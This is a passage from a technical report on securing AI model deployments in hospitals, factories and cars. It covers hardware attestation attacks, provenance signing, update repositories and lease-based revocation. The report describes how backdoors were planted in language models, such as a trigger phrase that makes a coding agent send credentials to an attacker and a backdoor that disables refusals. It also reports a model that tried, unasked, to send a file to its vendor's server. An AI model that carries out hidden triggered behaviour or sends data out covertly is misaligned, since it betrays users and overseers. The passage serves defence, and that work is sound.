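The same group has since found more attacks. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde forged attestation on Zen 4 and Zen 5 in 25 milliseconds or less by misusing the processor's internal connections in a different way. *Mior* (2026) describes another attack on those connections that also needs only software. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, AMD's security firmware against Mior dates from August, but the company did not plan to supply server makers with the accompanying platform firmware until December. The website that hosts *Mior* also lists a fourth attack in the series, Staleus, so a provider should probably expect more attacks.

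Intel's TDX is also vulnerable to a software attack that requires no decryption or forged evidence. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) reconstructed what users typed into a language model from the places in memory that the program touched. Before a model can process a prompt, a tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table and replaces it with a number. The host cannot read the encrypted table, but it can observe which parts the program visits and use the table's public layout to work out the text. This lookup happens on the main processor before the GPU starts work, so protecting the GPU does not prevent the attack. All three Xeon generations they tested were affected.

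TDXRay threatens the hospital's patients more than the provider because it exposes prompts, not weights. On a hospital's own server, an administrator could use it to read what doctors ask about patients. On a box that a vendor manages, the vendor's staff could do the same. Hornetz and colleagues wrote a replacement lookup whose memory accesses do not depend on the text, and found the slowdown acceptable for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

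The table leaves out several attacks, including BREAKFAST and the extraction of Milan's root seed, to keep to the main cases.

| Attack | What it achieved | Access needed | Equipment cost | Products | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Corrupted or replayed protected memory | Motherboard and host software | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Out of scope |
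| WireTap, 2025 | Extracted an attestation key | Motherboard and host software | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Extracted Intel attestation keys; gave false assurance about NVIDIA GPUs | Motherboard and host software | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Out of scope |
| DDRop, 2026 | Forged attestation on TDX; more limited effect on AMD | Motherboard and host software | Under $200 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Out of scope |
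| Fabricked, 2026 | Read and changed protected memory; forged attestation | Hypervisor and startup firmware | None | AMD SEV-SNP | Patches from November 2025 |
| Mior, 2026 | Read and changed protected memory; forged attestation | Hypervisor and startup firmware | None | AMD SEV-SNP | Patches from August 2026, some still due in December |
| TDXRay, 2026 | Reconstructed users' prompts | Hypervisor | None | Intel TDX | Out of scope; programs can avoid the leak |

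### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel responded to TEE.fail by repeating that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on Battering RAM. NVIDIA also promises no protection against sophisticated physical attacks on its GPUs.

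The vendors have a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks. They published these limits before the attacks appeared, and test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) notes that confidential computing has always excluded physical attacks. Chip makers control the processor but not the motherboard, the case or the room. They also designed these features mainly for cloud data centres, where the operator guards the building and would lose its business if customers caught it tampering. There, the features still protect a tenant from a compromised hypervisor and from administrators who work remotely, as most do.

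In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) concedes that the attacks need physical access, but argues that "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Chuang and colleagues make a similar point, noting that several blockchain networks use this hardware so that users do not have to trust the operator, and let anyone whose machine passes attestation join from any location.

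For edge AI, Schneier's argument is more convincing. The vendors' assumption means trusting a large company to guard its building when the machine is in the cloud, but on a customer's premises it means trusting the customer, whom the provider wanted the hardware to keep out. A provider willing to trust the customer could have relied on a contract for much of its protection. The hardware would still help against remote intruders and against administrators who are never alone with the server, and those cases are common enough to justify using it. But a provider should not assume that "protects the model from the customer" in a sales document covers a customer who can spend $200 and an afternoon on an attack.

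AMD has sometimes patched physical attacks even though it treats them as out of scope. It released firmware against BadRAM, a 2024 attack that used $10 of equipment to tamper with memory modules. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) listed patches for another attack that it described as physical and out of scope. Whether an attack gets fixed seems to depend partly on whether firmware can fix it. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update could change the memory encryption in existing processors. Servers on sale today will therefore probably remain vulnerable to interposers for as long as they are in use.

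### What a provider can do instead

Requiring current firmware is the easiest measure, and a provider has little reason to skip it. The broker can reject any server running firmware older than the fixed version. This addresses Fabricked on patched AMD servers but does not protect against an interposer.

Defending against interposers requires protecting the case. A lock and a seal would stop a technician with ten unobserved minutes, or at least show that someone had opened the case, but they would only delay an owner. A stronger option is an enclosure that detects opening and erases the keys inside, as hardware security modules do, which are the hardened boxes in which banks keep cryptographic keys. Rob Stubbs, a reader who replied to Schneier, argued that full physical protection would need mechanisms of this kind. They are harder to build around a GPU server, which needs strong airflow and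 occasional new parts. The provider would also need evidence that the enclosure is intact, because ordinary attestation covers firmware and software and would not change if the lid were off.

AMD's bulletin on BadRAM, *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, recommends good physical security and memory modules with locked configuration data. Soldering the memory to the board would make an interposer harder to fit, but another of Schneier's readers pointed out that a remote verifier has no reasonable way to confirm that the memory is soldered.

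Binding the evidence to a known machine is probably the most useful of the remaining measures. Chuang and colleagues describe two versions that blockchain projects are adopting. One checks that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre, and the other accepts only individual processors known to be in a safe place.

A location check is less useful to a model provider at the edge, because it can confirm only that the server is in the hospital, where the possible thief works. A list of accepted processors gives more protection. The provider, or an integrator it trusts, records the identity of the hospital's processor and GPUs at installation, and the broker rejects any others. A thief then can't use a key extracted from a second-hand server and has to attack the registered machine itself. The list adds some administration, since a replacement for a failed processor has to be registered before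 the scan reader can start.

A stolen key can be revoked, meaning declared invalid so that verifiers reject it, but only after someone learns of the theft. A forged report looks normal, so the first clue may be indirect, such as a registered server requesting its key from an unfamiliar network or more often than it restarts. Revoking one processor's key is simple, but if a flaw exposes the keys of a whole generation of processors, revoking them all would also shut out every honest customer with that hardware. Revocation also cannot retrieve weights that someone has already copied.

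The surest way to protect a model is to keep it off the customer's machine. A provider can keep its most capable model on its own servers and supply the site with a smaller one whose theft it could tolerate. A hospital with the smaller model then gets weaker answers locally or sends its hardest cases to the cloud, which may defeat its reason for buying a local system. The customer can also limit what an intruder could steal by keeping its own sensitive assets off the machine. An AI system that reads scans, for example, does not need credentials for the hospital's whole records system.

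### A guarded server room and a garage

These measures work far better in a hospital server room than in a private garage, even when the electronics are equally strong.

Only a few people can enter the hospital's server room, and a badge reader records when they do. To fit an interposer, somebody has to switch off a machine that radiologists are using, open it and put it back without a colleague asking why. That person also needs control of the host software, so a hospital can make the attack harder by giving physical access and software control to different people. The hospital itself could still order the attack, but it has a contract and a reputation to protect, and several employees would know. Attestation from a registered, patched server in a locked rack is reasonable protection here for a commercially valuable model. It would not be enough for weights that a foreign intelligence service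 might want, since the service would need to recruit only one or two people.

A car's owner can work on an attack every weekend for a year without having to hide it from colleagues. The 2025 and 2026 results do not apply directly to cars, because vehicle computers generally lack TDX and SEV-SNP, but the Berlin researchers did something comparable when they extracted the identity key from a Tesla Autopilot computer.

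Numbers also work against the carmaker. Suppose each owner independently has a small chance p of extracting the model, and n owners have the same one. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 500,000 cars has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being successfully attacked, the chance of at least one successful attack is over 99%. For 20 hospitals, it is about 2%, even with a much higher chance of 1 in 1,000 for each. These figures are invented, but no plausible improvement in a car's locks would bring the cars' overall risk down to that of the hospitals. The risk for factories falls in between, and depends mostly on whether the equipment sits in a locked cabinet or out on the line where contractors pass.

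A carmaker should therefore assume that its model weights will eventually leak, and concentrate on keeping one owner's successful attack from affecting other drivers. If each car has its own identity key, someone who extracts that key can impersonate only that car. The key that signs software updates should never be stored in a car, because anyone who extracted it could send false updates to other cars.

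## Checking models and data before they are loaded

Attestation alone does not stop a server from loading a harmful model, because approved software will also run a poisoned file. The main worry is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a rare phrase. Experiments in 2026 showed that planting a backdoor can cost under $50 and that tests can easily miss it. Customers therefore need good provenance records, which expose unauthorised changes but do not show that the original model was safe.

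### Two backdoors planted in 2026

The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters that Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. The company's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, from October 2026, describes how its researchers fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on 500 ordinary examples of a coding assistant using its tools and 125 in which a trigger phrase led to an attacker's command. This training took about 2.5 hours on one rented GPU and cost about $8. The whole project cost under $50.

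The researchers then ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The model issued the attacker's command in all 50 tests with the trigger and chose the right tool in all 50 tests without it. In a demonstration, the command sent a project's credentials to a server that the researchers controlled. Fifty tests can't rule out an occasional failure, but the attack would still be useful to an attacker if it sometimes failed. A smaller version with 1.5 billion parameters needed even less poisoned data. With 15 bad examples among 1,500, the trigger worked 75 to 98% of the time, while accuracy on normal requests stayed at 99 to 100%.

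The altered model contains the web address of the attacker's program rather than the program itself, so the attacker can replace the program months after a customer has installed the model.

"Abliterated" models have been edited to remove their ability to refuse requests. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models with that word in their names on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, most of them uploaded by individuals. Their weights differ from the original publisher's by design, so a mismatch between the two does not indicate a backdoor.

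*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) attacked a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters. The model uses the words in its input to look up learned values in a large table. A small group of other weights controls how those values enter the rest of the computation. The attack altered only these weights, which make up 32.8 million parameters, or about 0.02% of the total.

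Their backdoor disabled the model's refusals when the trigger was present. The model then gave harmful answers to 47.8% of 115 test requests from one benchmark and 64.0% of 50 from another, compared with 0.9% and zero without the trigger. The researchers trained a separate altered copy for each benchmark and used an AI model to judge the answers. A person who reviewed all 165 triggered answers disagreed with that judge on two. One altered copy got 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions right, compared with 87 for the original, so a customer would probably not notice anything wrong in daily use.

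BadEngram works less dependably than ProjectDiscovery's backdoor, but it shows that a check has to cover more than the table of learned values, which the attack leaves unchanged. Fogel and colleagues also wrote a program that compares the model's files with a list signed by the publisher before loading them. The program accepted the original model and rejected the altered one. It cannot detect a model that was already harmful when the publisher signed it.

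### Why provenance comes before testing

A joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, published in October 2026, advises customers that run published models to "establish provenance before behavior". Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that customers should first use a cryptographic signature to confirm that they have the file the publisher released. If a model has no signature, they should record its integrity as an open risk. The paper gives this reason: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

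Arithmetic supports this advice. If a behaviour appears with probability p in each trial, a tester needs about 3/p trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In October 2026 the AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried, without being asked, to send a file to an Alibaba server in Beijing. According to International Business Times UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, this happened in fewer than 1 in 100,000 actions, so a customer would need more than 300,000 test actions for a 95% chance of seeing it. Backdoors are even harder to find this way, because ordinary tests will almost never contain the secret trigger.

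The Cohere case also shows why customers need to test a model even after confirming its origin. Cohere competes with Alibaba. Outside researchers quoted in The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* thought the most likely cause was messy training, in which the model may have learned to save files to Alibaba's cloud by default. Nobody has suggested that a third party tampered with the file, so a valid signature from Alibaba would have given no warning.

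Tools that search for backdoors help somewhat. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner in February. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), it needs access to the model's files, works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, and does not catch every kind. Harabor and colleagues tried to disable backdoors in 16 models by adjusting their internal activity as they ran, but found no adjustment that worked reliably when the trigger was unknown.

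Later in the year, Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor called Lazarus by altering fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents could spot such edits when asked to look for them. But reliable detection required the original weights for comparison, and a customer has those only if someone recorded where the model came from.

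On edge devices, even a thorough test of the model may miss an attack that depends on the chip. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes one such attack, HAMLOCK, in which a malicious chip supplies half of the backdoor. Without that chip, the model misreads fewer than 1% of the trigger images.

### What each record proves

Suppose an integrator trains a model to read scans for a hospital. Someone can make a record at six points between the training data and the hospital's server, and each record can be used to answer a different question.

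| Step | Record | What it proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data and code | Hashes of the datasets and training code, with their origins | Which data and code the integrator used | The data may contain poisoned examples |
| Build system | Signed statement from the system that trained or converted the model | Which process turned those inputs into this file | An intruder may have controlled the system |
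| Signature | Signed list of hashes of the model's files | Who approved the files, and that nobody has changed them since | The signer may be careless or malicious, or may have lost the key to a thief |
| Bill of materials | List of the base model, datasets and software libraries | What the maker declares to be inside | The list may be incomplete or false |
| Delivery | Log of which version went to which site | Which copy the hospital should have | The version may be genuine but outdated |
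| Check at load | Comparison of the files with the signed list | That the server is loading the approved files | Any flaw in the approved files remains |

Signing is the most mature of these steps. *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper from the industry group CoSAI, presents it as the foundation for trust between model producers and users. The Open Source Security Foundation, another industry group, published a specification for model signing in 2025. The signer's software hashes each file in the model, lists the hashes and signs the list.

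The list should cover everything that affects the model's behaviour, including the chat template. This is a short piece of text and code, often bundled with the weights, that arranges the user's words before the model processes them. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* describes templates that secretly add instructions whenever the user's input contains a trigger phrase. A hospital that verified only the weights would miss such a change.

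The server should also check the signature before it opens the file, because model makers have often used a format called Pickle, which can run code as soon as a program loads the file. For the same reason, F5 Labs researchers quoted by Help Net Security warn customers not to treat a repository's own scan as a guarantee. Newer formats that store only numbers avoid the danger of code running when a file loads.

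The main open standard for the build system is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its first level requires only that a build record exists. The second requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record, and the third requires that service to keep its signing keys out of reach of the build steps. As described earlier, Microsoft also asks for attestation evidence about the build machine.

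A bill of materials lists what went into a product. The two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began with ordinary software and now have fields for models and datasets. Neither format provides a way to check whether the maker filled in those fields honestly. The list is most useful when someone discovers a poisoned dataset or a flawed base model, because a hospital can then look up within minutes whether its scan reader is affected. Microsoft also wants provenance to help investigators reconstruct which model acted on which data, and under which policy.

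At load, the program should copy the file into protected memory and hash that copy. If it hashes the file on disk and then reads it again, an administrator could swap the file in between.

### Approving changes made on site

Customers often change a model after it arrives. They may fine-tune it on their own data or compress it to fit a smaller device by storing each weight with fewer bits. Either change gives the file a new hash, so the provider's signature no longer matches. Microsoft wants approved changes to enter through a trusted build environment. Any other change on site then shows up as a mismatch with the approved measurements instead of silently becoming the new baseline.

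The provider can't sign a hospital's training data, so the customer needs its own signing key. The table shows a sensible way to divide this work.

| Local change | Who should sign | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights | The customer, or the integrator that did the training | The build record starts from an approved base model and dataset |
| Compressed version | Preferably the provider, otherwise whoever compressed it | A second party repeated the compression and got the same hash |
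| Retrieval documents | The system that indexes them, using the customer's key | Each document came from an approved source and an authorised person |
| Tool descriptions | The team responsible for the tool | The text matches the reviewed version exactly |

For the hospital, approving a newly fine-tuned model could work as follows:

1. An engineer fine-tunes the model on a separate machine, which records the hashes of the base model, the training data, the settings and the result.
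2. A second person tests the result and signs it with the hospital's key, which never sits on the server that reads scans.
3. The hospital adds the new hash to its verifier's approved list. If the provider's key broker also checks the model, the provider has to agree.
4. The server loads the new version and refuses any other.

The verifier accepts a change as legitimate only if an authorised person has signed it and its record leads back to an approved model. It treats any other change as tampering, even if an engineer made it with good intentions. The rule fails if both people at the hospital are dishonest or somebody steals the key.

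A second check is to compare the model's weights with those of its declared base model, which Microsoft's threat researchers recommend doing for every new version. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while implanting neurons like those in Lazarus greatly changes a few groups of weights. The comparison would probably miss ProjectDiscovery's backdoor, because that was made by ordinary fine-tuning with some bad examples mixed in. It also requires access to both sets of weights, so a hospital that runs a sealed proprietary model would have to rely on the provider or on an approved program inside the TEE to do it.

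These checks are easier when the customer's additions are kept in a separate file. Many fine-tuning methods train only an adapter and leave the base model unchanged. If the hospital loads the adapter separately instead of merging it into the base model's weights, the provider's signature on the base model stays valid, and the hospital has to approve only the adapter.

Training a model on clean local data does not remove a backdoor that was in the base model. In an experiment by Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026). The input's length triggered the backdoor, so a filter would find nothing unusual in the text.

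Local adaptation can also activate a dormant backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image models. Before adaptation, the trigger changed the result in 0.10% of cases on one test, no more than in a clean model. After the user adapted the model with a lightweight method called prompt learning, the trigger worked nearly 99% of the time. Two of the six defences the researchers tried rated every poisoned model as clean. A hospital should therefore repeat its tests on the adapted model, and again after compression, which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn can weaken a model's safeguards without hurting its performance.

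Retrieval documents change too often for a person to sign each one, so an automated system has to sign them under rules about who may add what. Tool descriptions explain what each tool does and when the model should use it. They are short and rarely change, so a team can review them the way it reviews code.

### Proving how a model was made

Signed records depend on the honesty of whoever wrote them. Property attestation reduces that dependence by having hardware sign evidence of how a model was produced or used. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, January 2026) presents such a system for large language models, built with an Intel TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

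For fine-tuning, the program inside the protected virtual machine hashes the base model, the training data and the settings as it loads them. It then fine-tunes the model, hashes the result and collects the GPU's own attestation. Intel's hardware signs all these values together with the measurement of the program and a challenge. A hospital that receives the evidence can confirm that its model came from a particular base model and dataset, even if the integrator keeps the dataset secret. The system can produce similar evidence for compression, a benchmark score or a single answer from a known model.

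Large datasets are a difficulty, because they often do not fit in protected memory. They stay on an ordinary disk, where an administrator could alter them during training, and the training program reads the records in random order. An ordinary hash would change with the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore turn each record d and its position number into a large number h, and multiply these numbers together:

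H = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q

Here ‖ means joining two values, and "mod q" means taking the remainder after division by q, a fixed 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so without the position numbers, an administrator could supply record 9 when the program asks for record 4, and vice versa, and the product would not change.

The table gives the running times for Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and for preparing a dataset. The "without" times come from the same protected machine, so the difference between the times with and without doesn't include the time that confidential computing itself adds.

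| Operation | Time without evidence | Time with evidence | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, data on disk | 258.1 minutes | 261.7 minutes | 1% |
| Compression | 773.8 seconds | 812.9 seconds | 5% |
| Benchmark test, data on disk | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
| Session of 50 questions | 227.0 seconds | 256.2 seconds | 13% |
| Single question | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |
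| Dataset preparation, data on disk | 236.1 seconds | 378.6 seconds | 60% |

These percentages are higher than the paper's own because Chantasantitam and colleagues divide the added time by a total that includes it. In their abstract, they report less than 11% for common operations. Measuring each record on disk takes about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the operation. This adds proportionally little to fine-tuning, which needs hundreds of milliseconds of computation per record, but a lot to dataset preparation, which takes about 4 milliseconds per record. If the dataset fits in protected memory, the added time for preparing it falls below 1%. Producing evidence for a single answer is slow because the program first has to hash the whole model.

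PAL\*M can prove which base model and dataset a model came from, but not that the dataset is safe. It could have certified ProjectDiscovery's backdoored model by providing valid evidence that it came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a dataset with a particular hash. That evidence helps only if someone trustworthy has examined the dataset. A person could read all 625 examples in a small dataset, but nobody will read hundreds of thousands. A certified benchmark score would not expose the backdoor either, because the model behaves normally without its trigger.

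The researchers checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for logical flaws in protocols. They assumed that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works as promised, and they excluded physical attacks and side channels. Someone who extracted an Intel signing key, as in TEE.fail, could sign false evidence about a model's training. The evidence is therefore most convincing when neither the seller nor the buyer physically controls the machine that did the training, for instance in a rented data centre. Producing the evidence also requires a server with a supported processor and GPU. Small devices can still benefit, because training usually happens on a server and the device only has to check the resulting signature.

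### Whether small customers can manage this

A clinic with one scan reader and no security staff will not run a build system and has nobody to act as the second signer. A small factory may not know that its camera supplier replaced a model. The objection that these customers cannot maintain provenance records is largely correct for records they would have to create themselves.

A clinic does not have to produce most of the records itself. The integrator already knows which base model and data it used, and it can spread the cost of signing across hundreds of clinics. The clinic's equipment can check the signature automatically each time it starts. The clinic then only has to refuse unsigned replacements, keep the original file and note which version is in use. A clinic that already keeps service records for its X-ray machine can easily do this.

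Relying on the integrator is risky because anyone who steals its signing key can send a poisoned model to every clinic it serves. The clinic also can't judge whether the integrator examined its training data. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls for independent auditors of AI models, like those for conventional software. Semgrep sells security tools, but the proposal would help small customers most, since large ones can hire their own experts.

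The objection is strongest for small customers that modify models themselves or download modified ones from strangers. If an anonymous account publishes an altered model without saying how it made the changes, even a large hospital's security team could not reconstruct the model's history. A small customer is safer with an unmodified model from a known publisher. If the model needs local knowledge, the customer can often give it documents to consult instead of changing its weights.

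## Updates, revocation and operation without a connection

A device that stays in service for ten years will need new models, security patches and sometimes new signing keys. The car industry has a well-developed public design for delivering these updates. Under this design, an attacker has to steal keys from two separate systems before a well-equipped car computer will accept malicious software. Revoking a model on a machine without a connection is harder, because no message can reach it. The usual solution is a lease, which lets the model run for a limited time unless it is renewed. But a lease short enough to stop a suspect machine quickly will also stop a legitimate one during an outage.

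### Two repositories with separate keys

Cars differ in their parts and options, so a carmaker's update server has to choose software for each one. The server signs its instructions to each car automatically with a key that is always online, so an intruder who takes over the server can use that key too. A key kept offline is much harder to steal but cannot sign anything on demand. The Linux Foundation slides *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) argue that earlier update systems forced carmakers to choose between customising updates and surviving a break-in.

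Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, avoids this choice by using two repositories. The Image repository holds the approved software files and lists of their sizes and hashes. People sign these lists with offline keys, perhaps once or twice a month. The Director repository has an inventory of every car's computers and uses online keys to sign instructions for one car at a time. A computer that performs the full check installs a file only if it appears in the signed data from both repositories.

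Each repository has four signing roles. The table shows them with example key counts from Uptane's deployment guidance, where "5 of 8" means that any five of the eight keys are enough to sign.

| Role | What it signs | Image repository | Director repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for all four roles | 5 of 8, offline | 5 of 8, offline |
| Targets | Names, sizes and hashes of files | 3 of 4, offline | 1, online |
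| Snapshot | Version numbers of the current Targets lists | 1 of 2, online or offline | 1, online |
| Timestamp | Which Snapshot is the latest | 1 of 2, online or offline | 1, online |

The Director needs only one key for each online role, because an intruder on the server could use all the online keys anyway.

A thief with the Director's online keys can choose only among files that the Image repository has approved. The thief could send a car incompatible files or withhold updates, but could not install new malware on a computer that performs the full check. A thief with the Image repository's offline keys is more dangerous because they can approve malware, though they still need the Director to select it for a car.

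Some of a car's small controllers are too slow to run the full check, so they verify only the Director's signature. An attacker who steals that one key can forge an update they will accept, and they have no secure way to replace the key over the air. The computer that runs a driving model should be able to run the full check, but an attacker might still reach a weaker controller on the same internal network.

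The holders of the Root keys can replace stolen keys. Uptane still advises carmakers to update the affected cars by hand, for instance at a dealership, which amounts to a recall for a large fleet. It advises this because, without trusted hardware, it is difficult to be sure that a remote update has repaired a compromised computer.

### How a new model reaches a car

Suppose a supplier has trained a better camera model for 500,000 cars that are already on the road. Under Uptane's standard and guidance, the update could proceed as follows:

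1. The supplier delivers the model, and the carmaker confirms its hash through a separate channel, such as a video call. An intruder in the delivery system then cannot swap the file unnoticed.
2. The holders of the offline keys sign the model's entry in the Image repository. The carmaker can let the supplier sign for its own files, but not for anyone else's.
3. The Director sends the model to a few reserved test cars.
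4. Each customer's car sends a signed report of the software on its computers. The Director compares the report with its inventory, works out which files are compatible and signs instructions for that car.
5. The car obtains the current time from a secure source, checks both repositories' signatures and expiry dates, and downloads the model. It checks the file's length, hash and intended hardware. It also monitors the download speed, because an attacker might slow the transfer to keep old software in place.
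6. The car backs up its working version and installs the new one when it is safe to do so, for example when parked.
7. The car sends a new signed report. Until the Director receives it, it should not send further updates that might conflict with either the old or the new version.

A partly installed update can cause problems for AI because models depend on matching code. If a car's new vision model installs but the code that prepares its camera images does not, the car may misread the road. Uptane does not guarantee that either all the files in a group install or none do. A carmaker can retry the update or call the car in for service. If every computer in the car has room for both the old and new versions, they can all confirm that the new one is ready before any of them switches. For a cabin assistant with 7 billion parameters at four bits each, storing the second version takes another 3.5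 gigabytes.

Testing on reserved cars will not reveal every fault, so a carmaker can also release the model in stages. IIoT World's *Securing AI at the Edge*, by an executive of the software company aicas, recommends starting with a small group of devices, watching the model's outputs for anomalies and being able to return to the last good model within seconds. If the first stage covers 1% of the 500,000 cars, a fault that affects 1 car in 1,000 should appear about five times, but one that affects 1 in 100,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing. Staging also makes the other 99% of cars wait, so a carmaker should release the update faster when it fixes a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting.

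### Protection against old versions

An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker who can reinstall it can restore the flaw. To prevent this, a device has to reject some versions that its maker once approved.

Uptane gives each file a release counter, and a computer refuses any file whose counter is lower than the installed file's. The counters are signed with the offline keys, so a thief who has only the Director's keys cannot change them. The carmaker does not have to raise the counter for every version. Suppose versions 7 and 8 of the camera model both have counter 3, while version 9 fixes a security flaw and has counter 4. A car can then go back from version 8 to version 7, but not from version 9 to version 8.

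If version 9 then turns out to miss stop signs, the carmaker can have the key holders approve version 8 again with counter 4, but that brings back the flaw. The model and the software that runs it should probably have separate counters. New models often do worse on some inputs for reasons unrelated to security, and with separate counters the carmaker could restore the old model without undoing a security patch. The device should also raise its stored counter only after the new version has started successfully. Otherwise a failed installation could leave it with no version it is allowed to run.

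Deleting old files from the Image repository gives further protection, but it can leave a car that has spent a year in a garage unable to update. The car may need to install version B before version C, and B may have been deleted.

### Who can refuse an update

By default, Uptane leaves the choice of updates entirely to the carmaker. Operators of large fleets, such as rental companies and armed forces, can take part in two ways. A fleet operator can run the Director itself, which gives it complete control over which approved files its cars install. Alternatively, the cars can require signatures from the carmaker's Image repository, the carmaker's Director and the fleet's own Director. An attacker who breaks into one Director then cannot force a bad combination of files onto a car, but either the carmaker or the operator can block an update. A carmaker may also let an individual owner negotiate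 over updates or replace the trusted keys, or use secure hardware to prevent this.

The arrangement with three signatures would suit a hospital well. The hospital could run each new version of its scan reader on a few hundred old scans with known diagnoses, and sign only if the results were acceptable. Refusing an update carries a risk, because the old version may contain a flaw that attackers know about. The provider can limit how long a refusal lasts by setting its key broker to reject the old version, and the law may require some updates.

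### How long a lease should last

Uptane's expiry dates limit what a car can install, but a car with expired update information should still start and run the software it has. A lease is stricter, because when it ends, the machine loses the key and the model stops.

Let L be the length of the lease and R the time between renewals. If the provider finds a machine untrustworthy just after a successful renewal, the provider can refuse the next one, but the machine can keep using the key for up to L. If the connection fails, the lease has between L − R and L left. An outage shorter than L − R therefore never stops the service, and an outage longer than L always does. With a 24-hour lease and hourly renewals, the service keeps running through any outage of less than 23 hours.

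The table applies this to two invented sites. The hospital renews its lease every hour and loses its connection for three days. The remote pumping station has no connection, and a technician brings a renewal every 14 days.

| Site | 24-hour lease | 30-day lease |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A distrusted server works for up to a day. The outage stops the scan reader for about two days. | A distrusted server works for up to 30 days. The outage has no effect. |
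| Pumping station | A distrusted machine works for up to a day. An honest one runs for only one day in every 14. | A distrusted machine works for up to 30 days. An honest one keeps running even if the technician misses a visit. |

The pumping station needs a lease of at least 14 days, because a shorter one would make the model unusable for part of each cycle. The hospital could take a seven-day lease, which would outlast the three-day outage and cut the longest possible misuse from 30 days to seven. But a cyberattack may have caused the outage, in which case the server would keep running when the provider has the most reason to distrust it.

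Giving assets leases of different lengths can ease this. Microsoft says a disconnected site should run risky AI operations only where the hardware can protect the assets and provide acceptable evidence, and should otherwise defer them or check again before running them. The hospital's server might keep reading scans for a week but lose its permission to write to patients' records after a day.

Customers also need protection from the provider's failures. If the provider's key broker breaks down, every customer with a 24-hour lease will lose the model within a day. If the provider goes out of business, nobody may be left to renew leases. A hospital should ask for an emergency lease extension that staff can load by hand, and for a third party to hold the keys in case the provider closes.

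Like revocation, a lease has no effect on weights that somebody has already copied. It also depends on the program inside the TEE to delete the key on time, so a customer that has broken the TEE, for example with one of the memory interposers described earlier, can ignore the deadline. The limit of L is realistic for a customer whose contract has ended, or for a machine with a newly discovered flaw that nobody has used yet. If an intruder goes unnoticed for a time D before anyone refuses a renewal, the total exposure can reach D + L.

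### A clock the owner cannot set back

An administrator who can set the machine's clock back by a day every evening can keep a 30-day lease from ever expiring. Updates also depend on the clock. According to Uptane, a car whose clock is too far ahead will reject valid updates as expired, and one whose clock is too far behind may accept old ones. Cars can get authenticated time over the internet. The guidance advises against using GPS as a secure time source because attackers often fake its civilian signals.

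A machine without a connection needs a battery-powered clock inside protected hardware. It can also store the latest signed time it has received and reject anything earlier. That record must also be in protected storage, or the owner could restore an old copy from a backup. At the pumping station, the technician can deliver a freshly signed time with each renewal. If the clock's battery fails between visits, the machine cannot determine how much of the lease is left. Treating the lease as expired is the safe choice for the provider, but the failure of a cheap battery could then stop the model for up to two weeks.

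Saving the time too often can wear out the memory in small devices. Memory that survives 10,000 writes would last about 27 years at one write a day, according to Uptane. At one write an hour, it would last only about 14 months, unless the device spreads the writes over many locations.

### Licences, revocation lists and logs without a connection

A disconnected machine can go through the same key exchange as a connected one if a technician carries the messages. The machine writes its signed evidence to a USB drive, and the technician takes the drive to a connected computer and brings back the broker's reply. This takes two trips unless the technician can get a signal near the site. To save a trip, the provider can issue the next licence in advance, but that licence is then based on older evidence.

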